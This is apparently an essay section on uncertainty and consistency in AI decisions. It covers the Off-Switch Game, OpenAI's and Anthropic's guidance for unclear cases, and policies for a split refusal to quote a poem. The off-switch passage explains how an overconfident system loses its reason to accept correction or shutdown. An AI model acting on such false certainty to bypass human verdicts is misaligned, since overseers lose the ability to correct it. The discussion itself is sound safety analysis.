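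### Uncertain beliefs and random actions

A well-known result in AI safety suggests that a machine should remain uncertain about what people want. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) consider a robot that can carry out an action, switch itself off, or wait for a person's decision. The action is worth $U$ to the person, which may be negative, and switching off is worth zero. The person knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

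If the person permits the action exactly when $U$ is positive, waiting has an expected value of $E[\max(U,0)]$. Without the person's decision, the robot can expect at most $\max(E[U],0)$. Waiting is never worse in expectation, and it is better whenever the robot thinks the action could either help or harm.

For example, suppose the robot believes there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10:

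| Robot's policy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Always act | 2 |
| Always switch off | 0 |
| Act half the time and switch off half the time | 1 |
| Always wait for the person's verdict | 6 |

The robot's belief has an entropy of 0.97 bits, but its best policy is to wait every time, which has a decision entropy of zero. Choosing at random between acting and switching off is worse than always acting. The argument therefore supports keeping uncertainty in a system's beliefs about what people want, but not making its behaviour random.

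The result also shows why false certainty can be dangerous. Suppose the person gives the wrong verdict with probability $e$, and the robot thinks the action is harmful with probability $q$, where $q$ is below one half. If help and harm are equally large, waiting for the verdict is better than acting only when $e < q$. If the person is wrong 30% of the time, a robot that sees a 40% chance of harm should wait, but a robot that sees a 5% chance should act without the verdict. Training that makes a system more certain than its evidence justifies may therefore remove the system's reason to accept correction.

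Language models may not fit this picture, because the proof assumes a robot that maximises expected value and has explicit beliefs about what the person wants. A split between refusing and complying is not good evidence that a model has such beliefs. But the distinction still matters for training. The training by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues made a model's verdicts on dilemmas more consistent but also made it hedge less. A developer who wants only the added consistency should test separately whether the trained model still expresses uncertainty and accepts correction.

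### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to be honest about uncertainty, but in unclear cases OpenAI relies more on specific rules and defaults, while Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement.

Under the October 2025 Model Spec, the model should default to inaction when two rules with the highest authority conflict. This should reduce entropy if the model recognises the conflict, although inaction isn't always the better choice. For information that has both legitimate and harmful uses, OpenAI asks for neutral facts without detailed instructions, which is a consistent partial answer.

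When a user's intent is unclear, the model should weigh the consequences of a wrong guess against the inconvenience of a question. If a user requests a Valentine's card, the model should ask for details, because a generic card would be of little use. If a user asks about colleges in Rochester, the model should answer for the city in New York and offer to cover another Rochester. If software will process the output, the model should usually go ahead despite some ambiguity.

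OpenAI also separates factual uncertainty from opinion. It says the model should express doubt when that doubt would or should affect what the user does, but should present an opinion as subjective rather than uncertain. If a user insists that the model pick a side in a debate, one acceptable reply is to announce the result of an "imaginary coin" flip. The user then knows that the choice reflects no judgement, which would not be clear if the model picked different sides in different samples without explanation.

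OpenAI has changed its rules since some of the studies above. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe a September 2025 switch from its earlier refusal style to "safe completion", which should make responses near safety boundaries more helpful and transparent. The notes also list updates in December 2025 and August 2026, but the summaries of those updates mention no change to the rules on conflicts or unclear intent.

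Even a detailed specification leaves gaps like the one in the funeral example. In an example from the copyright section of the October 2025 version, the assistant declines to give a song's full lyrics and offers to analyse its themes, but the section sets no limit on shorter quotations.

Anthropic's 2026 constitution moved away from simple lists of principles. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models should "generalize and apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules". In the constitution, Askell and colleagues acknowledge that rules are more predictable than judgement and make manipulation harder. They favour firm rules where mistakes would be very serious, and keep a short list of absolute prohibitions. Elsewhere, they generally prefer judgement, because no set of rules can cover every situation.

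Where the constitution is unclear, Claude should use the interpretation that makes the document most coherent. Claude then has the same aim in every sample, but it could still reach different conclusions about which interpretation is most coherent. Anthropic can reduce this variation with more specific instructions. In its announcement of the constitution, Anthropic mentions supplementary guidelines on subjects such as medical advice and cybersecurity requests. Claude should normally put these guidelines ahead of more general helpfulness.

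Askell and colleagues also recognise a risk similar to the one Creel and Hellman raise. Copies of a model share the same weights, so their choices are highly correlated and a consistent mistake can multiply. Anthropic's approach may adapt better to new situations, but one bad judgement could still be applied to everyone. OpenAI's approach makes more choices visible in advance. OpenAI argues that if the only rule were to be helpful and safe, people would have no specific boundaries to debate and would leave those decisions to the model.

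### Four policies for the funeral request

The developer could respond to the divided decision on the two verses in four ways:

| Policy | What two users get | What the developer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Train to the majority answer | The same decision, possibly chosen by chance | Almost nothing, unless the developer saved the earlier samples |
| Clarify the rule, then train | The same decision, with a published reason that they can dispute | Whether the model follows the new rule |
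| Keep the spread | Different decisions half the time | That something is unsettled, but only through repeated sampling |
| Act consistently and voice the doubt | The same limited help and the same explanation | Where the model reports doubt, from a single response |

Training a model to give the majority answer takes little effort, and it's reasonable when the two responses are about equally good, such as when a refusal to reproduce a poem could offer either a summary or a list of themes. It is a poor way to decide whether to give mourners the poem at all, because that choice affects people and should be made for a reason.

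Clarifying the rule takes more work. The developer might decide that the model may quote up to a quarter of a poem for a private reading, write down why, and add examples on both sides of the limit. Two users would then get the same answer and could object to the same written rule. If the model's answers to a two-verse request still split, the developer could rule out a gap in the rule as the cause. The clarified rule could still be wrong, or could reduce disagreement by requiring less, as some of the rules rewritten by He and colleagues did.

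Keeping the spread helps neither user. The one who gets a refusal can't tell that another attempt might succeed, and the one who gets the verses can't tell that the rules are unclear. The developer learns nothing from a single conversation either, because each one looks like a settled decision. The spread is useful only if the developer samples repeatedly, which they could do on a stored copy of the model.

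Under the last policy, the model might quote one verse every time, explain that it isn't sure whether quoting more is acceptable, and ask whether the user has permission. Both users would get some help and learn what information could change the answer. The developer could search conversations for this kind of doubt instead of sampling each request 20 times.

Even if a model voices doubt, someone must still choose one verse as the default. If the model adds the same caution to every answer, users can't tell from it which questions are hard. Evaluators could check whether the model voices doubt more often on requests that reviewers of the rules have labelled open.

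The model could refer high-stakes decisions to a person. This suits an AI agent inside a company better than a public chatbot, which may have nobody available to decide. Referral could also move the inconsistency from the model to the reviewers. If two reviewers interpret the copyright rule differently, two mourners could still get different answers, so the reviewers need a shared record of earlier decisions as much as the model does.

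The developer can also combine these policies over time. The model could act consistently and voice its doubt while the developer studies the gap, then follow the clarified rule once it is written. If the request is too rare to justify a new rule, the model can keep its cautious default. In each case, the developer should save the original samples before training, because the model's answers afterward may no longer show that the question was open.
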